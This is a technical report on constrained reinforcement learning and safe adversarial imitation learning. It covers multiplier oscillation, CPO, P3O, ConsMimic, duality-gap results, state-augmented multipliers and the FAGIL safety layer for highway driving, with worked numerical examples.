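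On PointGoal1, both ordinary multiplier methods did slightly worse than GAIL, which has no constraint. LGAIL finished 9.0 above the expert's average cost, an especially poor result because Shao and colleagues had given it a stricter limit, 90% of the cost of the expert's lowest-cost episode. Among the adversarial methods, only the meta-gradient and alternating versions had no excess cost. Behavioural cloning also had none, and it earned 81% of the expert's reward. The meta-gradient version doesn't reliably solve the problem, since its excess cost on CarButton1 was 13.3, compared with 1.3 for the plain multiplier.

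None of this tests a hard constraint, because a policy can have no excess cost and still violate the rule as often as the expert does. The PointGoal1 expert incurs a cost of about 51 in an episode of 1,000 steps, so it violates the rule on about one step in twenty.

### Why multipliers oscillate

A multiplier at its ideal value would keep the policy's cost at the limit, but the update rule often overshoots that value. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost has just fallen back to the limit. The large penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, the multiplier falls too far, and the cost rises again.

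A simple model shows the cycle. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the ideal multiplier is 1. In each round, the multiplier changes by 0.1 times the excess cost, and the policy's cost then falls by 10 times the multiplier's excess over 1. The last column adds a correction described below.

| Round | Multiplier | Cost | Cost with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 20 |
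| 2 | 2 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 35 | 27.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 35 | 24.5 |

Without the correction, round 6 is the same as round 0 and the cycle repeats forever. The cost averages exactly 25 over a cycle, but if training stops at round 5, the final policy's cost is 10 above the limit.

Stooke and colleagues explain this with control theory. The usual rule is an integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors, and such controllers tend to oscillate. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds when the cost is rising:

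μ = max(0, K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (latest increase in cost))

The sum cannot fall below zero, and the last term treats decreases in cost as zero. The correction in the table is a proportional term with K_P = 0.05. It makes the penalty fall as soon as the excess does, and the swings shrink from 10 to about 3 within one cycle. The derivative term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

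In 2020 experiments with the usual rule, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. Raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings smaller and faster, but a very high rate reduced the reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. The proportional term damped the oscillation over a wide range of learning rates while keeping rewards high.

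If all rewards become ten times larger, the multiplier has to become ten times larger to have the same effect. This matters particularly in adversarial imitation, where the discriminator can change the size of the imitation reward throughout training and the multiplier has to keep adjusting. Stooke and colleagues also rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient before weighting the two. On PointGoal1, training then went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. However, they used fixed reward functions, and a reward whose scale changes during training is a harder case.

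Another common remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a quadratic penalty on the violation, which can damp oscillation in a similar way. However, *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports no consistent improvement from adding it to soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The paper's explanation is that soft actor-critic draws actions from a normal distribution, and that the extra penalty doesn't remove the optimisation problem's underlying difficulty.

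### Computing a new multiplier for every update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid carrying a multiplier over from one round to the next. Their method, CPO, puts the cost limit into the policy update itself. Each update looks for the policy that

- has the highest expected reward advantage,
- has an estimated cost J(π_k) + E[A_c]/(1 − γ) of at most d, where π_k is the current policy, and
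- stays within a trust region, meaning that its average KL divergence from π_k is at most δ.

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The trust region is needed because the estimates use states the current policy visited, so they become unreliable for a very different policy.

For a neural network, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, which gives a small problem it can solve efficiently. The solution includes a multiplier, but CPO computes it from scratch for every update. If no step inside the trust region can bring the cost within the limit, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost. It then shortens the step, if necessary, until the sample estimates satisfy the conditions.

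For example, a policy might have two parameters. Raising either by 1 adds 1 to the reward, but raising the first also adds 1 to the cost. The trust region limits the total movement to 1.

| Current cost | Change in the two parameters | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 below the limit | +0.71, +0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 below | +0.50, +0.87 | 0.42 |
| At the limit | 0, +1 | 1 |
| 0.5 above | −0.50, +0.87 | 1.58 |
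| 2 above | −1, 0 | None (recovery step) |

The multiplier depends only on the current position, so it cannot build up over many rounds and then overshoot.

Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on the cost of the new policy after an ordinary update:

J(π_k+1) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound doesn't involve the reward, so it would still hold with a reward that a discriminator keeps changing. But it is weak. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound gives no information once ε is above about 0.07. The practical algorithm also relies on approximations and samples that the proof doesn't cover.

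In their 2017 experiments, Achiam and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for running in a circle or collecting apples, and limited how often they left a safe area or touched bombs. CPO kept the frequency of these events close to the limit. Training with an ordinary multiplier usually met the limit by the end, but not throughout. On one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about round 350. The frequency then rose faster than the multiplier could. In two simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

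Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which simple multiplier methods matched or outperformed CPO in Safety Gym.

### Penalising only the excess

A multiplier applies to every unit of cost, including cost that the limit allows. If the penalty applies only to the excess, a fixed weight can work even with a positive limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call their version P3O. Its policy update in effect maximises

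expected reward − κ max(0, J(π) − d)

The penalty is zero below the limit. The penalized problem provably has exactly the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier at the solution.

In the speeding example with a limit of 5%, the multiplier at the solution is 0.43. A penalty of 2 on all speeding reduces speeding to 0.8% of steps, which is far below the limit and further from the expert's behaviour than necessary. If the penalty applies only to the excess over 5%, with κ = 2, the best policy speeds on exactly 5% of steps. Any κ above 0.43 gives the same result, so the designer only needs to choose a large enough weight.

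A very large κ is still a problem because P3O, like CPO, estimates an update's effect from states the old policy visited. Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows in proportion to κ. They either increase κ gradually up to a maximum or rescale the advantages so that one fixed κ works across tasks.

They compared P3O with CPO and with an ordinary multiplier on two tasks similar to those of Achiam and colleagues.

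| Method | Ant-Circle reward | Ant-Circle cost (limit 50) | Point-Gather reward | Point-Gather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |

CPO exceeded both limits. On Ant-Circle, the multiplier method used little more than half of the allowed cost and earned the least reward. P3O's cost of 0.51 on Point-Gather is within the margin of error of the limit. These tasks have fixed rewards, but in adversarial imitation the multiplier at the solution can change with the discriminator, so a value of κ that was large enough in one round may be too small later.

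### Making the task the constraint

The methods so far maximise imitation and limit a cost. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, use the same mathematics to protect a robot's task from poor demonstrations. Their method, ConsMimic, solves

maximise v_style(π) subject to v_task(π) ≥ q v*_task

The style value v_style is the expected total imitation reward, and v_task is the expected total of a reward that the designer wrote for the task. v*_task is the best task value so far, and q is the share of it that the policy has to keep. The imitation reward comes from a discriminator for walking robots, while for a robot arm it measures the distance from a recorded motion.

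Training starts with the task reward alone, which gives a first value for v*_task. The program then adds the style reward and raises v*_task whenever the policy does better. The limit therefore always refers to a level that some policy has actually reached. When task performance falls below the limit, the multiplier rises and shifts weight from style to task. The policy update uses the combined advantage

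A = σ(μ)A_task + (1 − σ(μ))A_style, where σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^−μ)

The two weights add up to 1, so a large multiplier cannot make the update very large. The ratio of the task's weight to the style's is e^μ, so adding 1 to μ multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. Wen and colleagues use this bounded form to make training more stable, accepting that it may not reach the exact solution of the constrained problem.

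ConsMimic was tested on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The humanoid had to climb stairs and cross stepping stones, although its demonstrations came from flat ground. With style fixed at half of the total reward weight, the humanoid imitated well but failed on both kinds of terrain. ConsMimic's task reward was close to that of training on the task alone, and it imitated better than every policy trained with a fixed weighting that could do the tasks. On the arm, q worked as intended. The policy ignored the demonstration with q = 1, but with q = 0.8 it followed the demonstration fully while still meeting the limit.

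The researchers also ran the policy on a real four-legged robot. It used 1,143 joules of mechanical work, 14.5% less than the 1,337 joules used by a policy trained on the task alone. The standard deviations were about 500 joules over only eight runs, so this difference is uncertain.

ConsMimic enforces a minimum level of task performance, not safety. The four-legged robot's task reward combines rewards for walking at the right speed with a fixed penalty for unwanted contact between its thighs and other objects. The constraint applies to the total, so better walking can make up for more contacts. To limit contacts directly, a designer would need a separate cost and a second multiplier.

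In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) make imitation the constraint instead of the objective. Their method, which doesn't use a discriminator, maximises the task reward while requiring the policy to stay close to an expert who obeys unstated constraints. They too warn that multipliers can oscillate and that the result depends on the starting value.

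### When the limit is zero

For a hard constraint, the limit is zero and the update becomes

μ ← μ + αJ(π)

When the cost limit is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because costs are never negative. The penalty therefore grows with every recorded violation and otherwise stays the same.

This removes the repeated swings, but any overshoot is permanent. An untrained policy may violate the constraint often. At an average of 50 violations per episode and a learning rate of 0.05, the plain rule raises the multiplier by 250 in 100 rounds. The multiplier stays that high after the policy has improved, even if a value of 5 would now be enough. Starting with a low learning rate reduces the overshoot but also delays the penalty.

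Later in training, the multiplier rises too slowly. When violations fall to one in every 100 episodes, it gains only 0.0005 per round on average and takes 2,000 rounds to rise by 1. In the speeding example, where no finite penalty is enough under GAIL, the multiplier's growth determines how fast speeding declines. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps, and the policy and discriminator adjust fully between multiplier updates. The number of speeding steps per episode after k rounds is then about 1/(αk), or 20/k, which falls to 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 1,000 but never reaches zero.

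The alternatives also have difficulties when the limit is zero. With alternating steps, a single violation in a batch removes imitation from the whole update. CPO also drops imitation from an update whenever one step cannot bring the estimated cost down to zero. P3O penalizes only the cost above the limit, which is now all of it, so its penalty becomes an ordinary penalty on cost. P3O's guarantee also requires a finite multiplier at the solution, and the speeding example has none.

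## Requirements that no weighting of rewards can express

Once a multiplier settles, it is a fixed penalty weight, but for some requirements no fixed weight leads training to the right policy. These requirements specify something between two extremes, such as a small but positive amount of risk or an even split of time between several places. A rule against ever colliding is easier because the right policy is itself an extreme, and Massiani and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which a finite penalty enforces the rule.

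### A risk worth taking one time in ten

Massiani and colleagues also give an example where a penalty fails. A policy chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may be at most 0.01. If the policy takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected reward and its discounted risk both equal 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit therefore has θ = 0.1.

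Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a penalty w for failing. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so discounting reduces it to a tenth, and the policy's expected total is 0.1θ(1 − 0.1w).

| Penalty w | Expected total | Best θ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01θ | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | Any value |
| 11 | −0.01θ | 0 |

Only a penalty of 10 makes θ = 0.1 optimal, but it makes every other θ optimal too, including θ = 1, whose risk is ten times the limit. The penalty also does not depend on the limit. If the designer allowed a risk of 0.05, the right θ would be 0.5, but the penalty would still have to be 10.

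Ties like this arise whenever a fixed reward makes a policy that randomises between actions optimal. With a fixed reward and no constraint, some best policy is always deterministic, meaning it takes the same action every time it is in a given state. Under a constraint, the best policy often has to randomise. A fixed reward can make such a policy optimal only by making the actions it mixes equally good, and then any other mixture of them is just as good.

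### Three places, a third of the time each

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that monitors two sites. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. If the robot picks each available action with probability 1/2, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

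A weighted reward for this task gives 1 for each step at the base, w₁ for each step at the first site and w₂ for each step at the second.

| Weights | What the best policy does in the long run |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Spends half its time at the base, so at least one site gets a quarter or less |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Neglects the site with the lower weight |
| At least one above 1 | Stays at one site for ever |
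| Both equal to 1 | Anything, because every policy earns 1 per step |

A more elaborate reward would not help, because every fixed reward on states and actions has at least one best policy that is deterministic. Such a policy always leaves the base for the same site, so it neglects at least one of the two and fails the task.

### A trade-off curve with two reachable points

The third example has no policy in it, only a number x between 0 and π/2. It comes from Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper they have since revised, which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning. The problem is to

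minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε

The cosine falls as x rises, so the solution is the largest permitted value, x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x is π/6 and the cosine is 0.87.

With a penalty, the problem is to minimise cos x + w sin x. This function is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is at its maximum. At a weight of exactly 1, the two ends tie, and both still give a lower value than π/6. The Lagrange multiplier for ε = 0.5 is 0.58, and at that weight the penalised objective is highest at π/6.

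This failure is worse than a tie, because the right answer is not optimal at any weight. Ramirez and colleagues explain it with the curve of possible trade-offs between objective and constraint. A fixed weight can reach only the points on the curve's convex envelope. Here the curve is a quarter circle that meets its envelope only at its two ends, so no fixed weight can reach the points between them.

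A multiplier that keeps changing can reach the points in between, but it needs damping, such as the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues added. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right x at every limit they tested when they used damping, but without it x either oscillated or got stuck at one end.

### What a zero duality gap guarantees

The cosine problem has a duality gap, which is the difference between the true optimum and the best bound that any multiplier gives. For ε = 0.5, the true minimum is 0.87 and the best bound is 0.5. The gap would close if x could be random and only the average sine and cosine mattered. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average cosine of 0.5, which equals the bound.

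Policies can randomise, and an expected-cost constraint applies to an average. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this to prove that constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap. Mixing the occupancy measures of any two policies, in any proportion, gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose expected reward and cost are the same mixture of the first two policies' values. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, unlike in the cosine problem. If rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit, the right multiplier gives exactly the constrained optimum. Paternain and colleagues concluded that weights and limits produce the same set of trade-offs.

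The theorem establishes that two values are equal, but it does not identify which policy achieves them. In the monitoring problem, the best policy spends a third of its time at the base, so the constrained optimum is 1/3. With both multipliers at 1, the Lagrangian gives a reward of 1 on every step and subtracts 1/3 for each of the two requirements, leaving 1/3. The gap is zero, but a robot that never leaves the first site also achieves 1/3 under the Lagrangian. The same four researchers drew this distinction in their 2021 paper. The policies that solve the constrained problem are always among the best policies for the right multiplier, but that set can also contain policies that do not solve it, and in the monitoring problem it contains every policy.

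Even the zero gap has conditions. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove that when a neural network represents the policy, the dual value can fall short of the true optimum by up to

(B + Λ)ε/(1 − γ)

where B is the largest possible reward, Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem, and ε measures how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. With γ = 0.99, the approximation error counts a hundredfold. The dynamics also have to be known or fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works through a case where a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and finds a gap that disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants a limit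 to hold across many possible road conditions therefore can't rely on the theorem.

One way to remove the ties is to add a strictly convex term, such as an entropy bonus. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that with such a term, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the right fixed penalty. In the first example, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 is enough, and a penalty of 12.2 then gives only θ = 0.1. The designer still has to find this penalty, which depends on both the entropy weight and the limit.

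### Carrying the multiplier as part of the state

Ordinary multiplier training doesn't solve the monitoring problem either. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran it for 400,000 rollouts, the robot's policy kept switching between always staying at the first site and always leaving it. The robot's time at that site averaged out correctly over training, but stopping at any point would have left it with a wrong policy.

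Their remedy is to give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input, and to keep updating them after training has finished.

1. During training, the program draws states and multiplier values at random. It trains the policy to earn the highest weighted reward for whatever multipliers it receives. The multipliers don't adapt at this stage.
2. When the policy runs, every multiplier starts at zero. After each block of steps, the program raises the multiplier of any requirement that fell short during the block and lowers the multiplier of any that did better than required.

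Their run on the monitoring problem used blocks of ten steps and a learning rate of 0.5. A block spent away from a site raises that site's multiplier by 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and a block spent entirely at the site lowers it by about 0.33. The multiplier can stay level in the long run only if the robot spends a third of its time at the site. When a site's multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other site's, the robot goes there and stays until the multiplier has fallen.

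The multiplier acts as a memory of how far each requirement has fallen behind. A policy with memory does not need to randomise, since the robot could repeat the sequence base, first site, first site, base, second site, second site. A policy that depends only on the robot's current location cannot follow that sequence, because it has no record of which site the robot visited last.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the long-run averages meet every requirement and the reward comes within a fixed margin of the best possible. A smaller learning rate makes this margin smaller. In a larger test, a simulated agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The augmented policy also reacts faster than a policy trained with ordinary multipliers, which has to relearn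 its behaviour each time the multiplier crosses a threshold. On the monitoring problem, relearning took about 8,000 rollouts, while the augmented policy switched at once.

An alternative is to average all the policies from a long training run. But averaging the networks' parameters doesn't produce the average policy, so the program would have to store every version of the network.

The method has two drawbacks for safety. The multipliers start at zero, so the cost has no effect on the policy at first, and the policy starts avoiding violations only after they have accumulated. That may be acceptable for battery use, but hardly for collisions. The proof also assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

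### Whether the failures carry over to adversarial imitation

The argument in this part is this report's own. It starts from GAIL with an ideal discriminator, which minimises a divergence between occupancy measures. A state-action pair that the expert visits with occupancy ρ_E and the policy with occupancy ρ contributes

ρ_E log(ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ)) + ρ log(ρ/(ρ_E + ρ))

The second derivative of this with respect to ρ is ρ_E/(ρ(ρ_E + ρ)), which is positive wherever the expert visits the pair. The objective is therefore strictly convex there, so by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's reasoning, a penalty can select an intermediate frequency. In the speeding example, a penalty of 0.43 makes speeding on 5% of steps the only optimum. In the monitoring problem, if the expert divided its time equally between the three places, an equal division would be the only optimal policy without any weights.

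Pairs that the expert never visits add nothing to the divergence, however often the policy visits them, so two policies that differ only in such pairs can still tie. With a single penalty and no other added reward, this tie is harmless, because two policies with the same divergence and the same penalised total must also have the same expected cost. If the designer also adds a reward for speed, as Li and colleagues did in one InfoGAIL test, that reward can offset a reckless policy's extra penalties, and policies with different costs can tie again.

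Within a single policy update, however, the discriminator is fixed, so the policy optimizes an ordinary reward like the one in the monitoring problem. Suppose the penalty for speeding is 0.43.

| Policy's current speeding | Extra imitation reward for speeding | Best policy for this fixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of steps | 0.59 | Always speeds |
| 5% | 0.43 | Any frequency |
| 6% | 0.31 | Never speeds |

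If each update found the best policy for the current reward, training would swing between the extremes. GAIL instead updates the policy only slightly before retraining the discriminator, and the new reward pushes the frequency of speeding back towards 5% from either side. The changing discriminator leads the policy to this intermediate frequency, much as the changing multipliers do for the robot.

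*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that a fixed reward cannot always express a goal that is a convex function of the occupancy measure. Such goals include both imitation and constrained problems. The paper recasts them as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. In GAIL, the discriminator is the player that chooses the reward.

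A designer who saves the final discriminator, adds the penalty and trains a new policy on that fixed reward may therefore get any of the tied policies, not necessarily the final one from the original training. An entropy term, which GAIL usually omits, would prevent this. Ho and Ermon prove that entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so with this term each fixed reward has a single best policy.

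The failure in the cosine problem can also occur when the policy is a neural network. The proof that there is no duality gap needs a policy for every mixture of two occupancy measures, and many networks can't represent those mixtures. For example, a network that draws its steering angle from a normal distribution can represent a driver who always passes an obstacle on the left or one who always passes on the right, but not one who does each half the time, because the average of the two angles steers straight at the obstacle. Among the policies this network can represent, some of the best trade-offs between imitation and cost may be ones that no fixed weight can find. Even if a network can represent the mixtures, gradient training may stop at a local optimum.

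It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Shao and colleagues' plain multiplier often failed to keep the cost within its limit, but oscillation and noisy estimates could explain that equally well.

### Stating a limit instead of a weight

Ramirez and colleagues make two further arguments against fixed weights, neither of which depends on the cosine problem. One concerns accountability. A limit such as "at most 1% of drives leave the road" is either true or false of a given policy. Other people can check it, report it and object to it, and anyone who relaxes it has to change the stated number. RAIL's penalty weights do not state a requirement that can be checked in this way. Lowering one would relax the requirement just as raising a limit would, but it would look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must never produce an unsafe response.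 With a fixed penalty, the model may end up producing a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, a trade-off that nobody proposed.

Stating a limit makes a requirement visible without making it strict, as the usual limit of 25 on Safety Gymnasium shows.

Paternain and colleagues point out that the weight on safety has no straightforward relation to the probability of staying safe, which is what the designer cares about. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that a reward with the right penalty built in for one environment isn't guaranteed to work under new dynamics or new limits.

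The other argument is that tuning a penalty weight takes repeated training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most 50% of its connections, and accepted any result within one percentage point of that limit. They started with a very low and a very high penalty weight and repeatedly tried a value in between, training the network in full each time.

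| Training run | Penalty weight | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The paper cites earlier work reporting that a method with an explicit limit can do this in one run. It also says that overshooting the target hurts performance, but this experiment hardly supports that, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, including the one that kept only a quarter of the connections.

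A second experiment shows the harm of overshooting more clearly. A simple classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as learning rates for a multiplier. No penalty weight came within a percentage point of 70%, and the closest gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. The multiplier reached the target with 15 of the 20 learning rates, with an accuracy of 84%. It settled at 1.83, between two of the weights they had tried, 1 and 2.15, and they concede that a finer search might have found a weight that works. So the experiment is evidence that weights are harder to tune, but it doesn't show that no weight works.

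Both experiments use supervised learning on small problems, where the program can measure the constraint accurately at every step. In reinforcement learning, the program has to estimate it from a limited number of rollouts, and multipliers have been much less dependable. Adding a multiplier slowed training by only about 5% in one of the experiments and less than 2% in the other.

Ramirez and colleagues accept several objections as limits on their position:

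- A penalty is the better choice for a preference with no natural threshold, such as a smoother ride.
- Fixed penalties are simple to use, and with moderate tuning they are often good enough where some violation is tolerable.
- Constrained problems can be hard to solve. Multipliers may oscillate or diverge, and damping them adds settings that need tuning of their own.
- A model that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data. Penalties have the same weakness.

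They also exempt penalties that apply only to the excess over a limit, like the one in P3O. Such a penalty depends on the policy's average cost and so isn't a fixed reward for each step, which is why it can succeed where a fixed weight fails. In the example with the risky action, suppose the designer subtracts κ times the amount by which the discounted risk exceeds 0.01. For any κ above 1, the best policy takes the risky action exactly 10% of the time.

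If a program can exploit the structure of the set of permitted solutions, they recommend building the requirement into the model or projecting each update back into that set over using multipliers. Both methods ensure that the requirement holds throughout training.

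## Restricting the actions instead of the reward

A safety layer is a part of the policy that replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one before the car or robot acts. Forbidden actions therefore have probability zero, regardless of the reward the discriminator assigns them. In the speeding example, no finite penalty eliminates speeding under GAIL, but a layer that caps the speed eliminates it from the first round of training. Such a layer also provides the enforcement that RAIL's convergence theorem assumes.

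The hard part is computing which actions to permit. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) gives a way to do this for policies that imitate highway drivers. Its method, FAGIL, trains a policy using GAIL with a safety layer in place.

### How FAGIL chooses an action

Let d(s) be minus the car's distance from the nearest vehicle or road edge, with a positive value meaning a collision. For an action a in state s, define

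w(s,a) = min over the car's later behaviour of [ max over the other drivers' behaviour and all later times of d ]

The action is safe if w(s,a) ≤ 0. The car then has some plan that avoids a collision up to the horizon T, whatever the other drivers do within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration. Choosing only safe actions keeps the car inside a version of the viability kernel that accounts for the worst the other drivers could do within those limits.

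At each time step, FAGIL does the following.

1. The policy network proposes a forward and a sideways acceleration. It draws them from a normal distribution or from a normalising flow, a network that bends a simple distribution into a more flexible one while keeping its density computable.
2. The program divides the possible accelerations into a grid of about 10 by 10 boxes and checks the action at the centre of each box. It simulates emergency braking and evasive manoeuvres after that action, and compares the car's path with the area that each other vehicle could reach. Trying only a few manoeuvres may miss a safe action, but it cannot approve an unsafe one.
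3. If the centre is safe by a large enough margin, the program approves the whole box.
4. If the proposal lies in an approved box, the safety layer leaves it alone. Otherwise it shifts the proposal's box onto the nearest approved one, and the proposal moves with it.
5. The program stores the manoeuvre that made the chosen action safe. If no box passes at the next step, the car carries on with the stored manoeuvre.

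Step 3 relies on Lipschitz continuity. A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the change in its input. So if w = −m at the centre of a box, every action within a distance m/L of the centre is safe too. Geiger and Straehle prove that w is Lipschitz in the action, with

L = α max(1, βᵀ)

where α is the Lipschitz constant of d and β limits how much one time step can magnify a difference between two states or actions. In their highway task α is 2. If β were 1.1 and the horizon 20 steps, L would be about 13.5, and a margin of 1 metre would cover only accelerations within 0.07 m/s² of the centre. A long horizon can therefore make the program reject many boxes that are in fact safe.

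A second version, FAGIL-E, checks the corners of each box instead and needs no Lipschitz constant. If w is convex in the action, its largest value in a box is at a corner, so the box is safe if all its corners are. The highway task only roughly meets the conditions for this, so the strict guarantee applies only to the Lipschitz version, FAGIL-L.

One safe action at the start is enough to keep the car safe until the horizon, because each approved action comes with a stored manoeuvre to follow it, and the car can always fall back on the latest one. The guarantee fails if another driver exceeds the assumed limits or the model of the car's motion is wrong.

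### Why training needs the policy's density

For continuous actions, GAIL's policy update follows the gradient of the action's log probability density, weighted by the rewards that came after the action. Soft actor-critic, which FAGIL uses for this step, also needs the density to compute its entropy term. A safety layer changes the density because it can map several proposed actions to the same final action.

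Suppose a car can accelerate at between −4 and 4 m/s², the boxes are 2 m/s² wide, and both boxes with positive acceleration are unsafe. The layer shifts both of them onto the box from −2 to 0. The car can then end up at −1.5 m/s² because the network proposed −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5. If proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density of the final action at −1.5 is the sum of three known numbers:

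0.130 + 0.352 + 0.018 = 0.50

The boxes have equal widths, so the formula only adds the densities. If the layer stretched or shrank a box, the formula would also divide by the change in size.

Simpler layers lack this property. A layer that sends every unsafe proposal to one safe action gives that action a probability of 0.5 in the example, and a point with positive probability has no density. Moving each proposal to the nearest safe action does the same here, since every unsafe proposal becomes 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls the resulting problem action aliasing. Proposals of 0.5 and 2.5 lead to the same action and the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which was closer to being safe.

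Another option is to discard unsafe proposals and draw again. This divides the original density by the probability of a safe proposal, which gives 0.130/0.5 = 0.26 at −1.5. That probability is easy to compute for one acceleration. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) notes that for irregular safe sets it is an integral with no general formula, and that accurate numerical methods take exponentially longer as the number of action dimensions grows. Earlier work avoided the integral by using the original density, which the paper says severely degrades performance. The paper instead approximates the safe set with boxes.

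FAGIL's layer also has a drawback, because its output jumps at the edges of boxes. In the example, a proposal of −0.1 stays as it is, but a proposal of 0.1 becomes −1.9, so a tiny change in the network's proposal turns coasting into firm braking. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that these jumps may complicate training.

If training treats the layer as part of the environment, it does not need the density of the final action, because the update changes the probability of the proposal, whose density is always known. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way, and deployed with the same filter, can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the constraints. The proof does not cover how long this takes. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator would still have to score the final action, because the demonstrations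 record only the actions the expert took.

### Adding the layer only after training

Computing safe actions is slow, so training with ordinary GAIL and adding the layer only when the policy runs saves time. This is just as safe, but the layer may then force the policy into states it never encountered in training.

Geiger and Straehle illustrate this with a driver who always follows the vehicle ahead at a constant distance. A policy trained by ordinary GAIL accelerates by mistake with a small probability δ at each step. When it does, it gets too close and then drops back, as it learned to do in training. With the layer attached, the policy is not allowed to get too close, and by then the only safe action left is to pull onto the side strip. The policy never visited the side strip in training, so it has not learned how to leave and stays there forever.

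The table gives the expected number of steps the car spends away from the expert's position, for δ = 0.001. The last column is an upper limit for a policy trained with the layer, assuming it gets as close to the expert as the GAIL policy does.

| Steps in the episode | GAIL, no layer | Layer added after training | Layer in training (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
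| 1,000 | 3 | 368 | 8 |

The upper limit comes from a short argument. Suppose the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures (half the sum of their absolute differences, without discounting) is at most ε. The average cost per step then differs by at most 2ε times the largest possible cost c, so over T steps the gap is at most

2εTc

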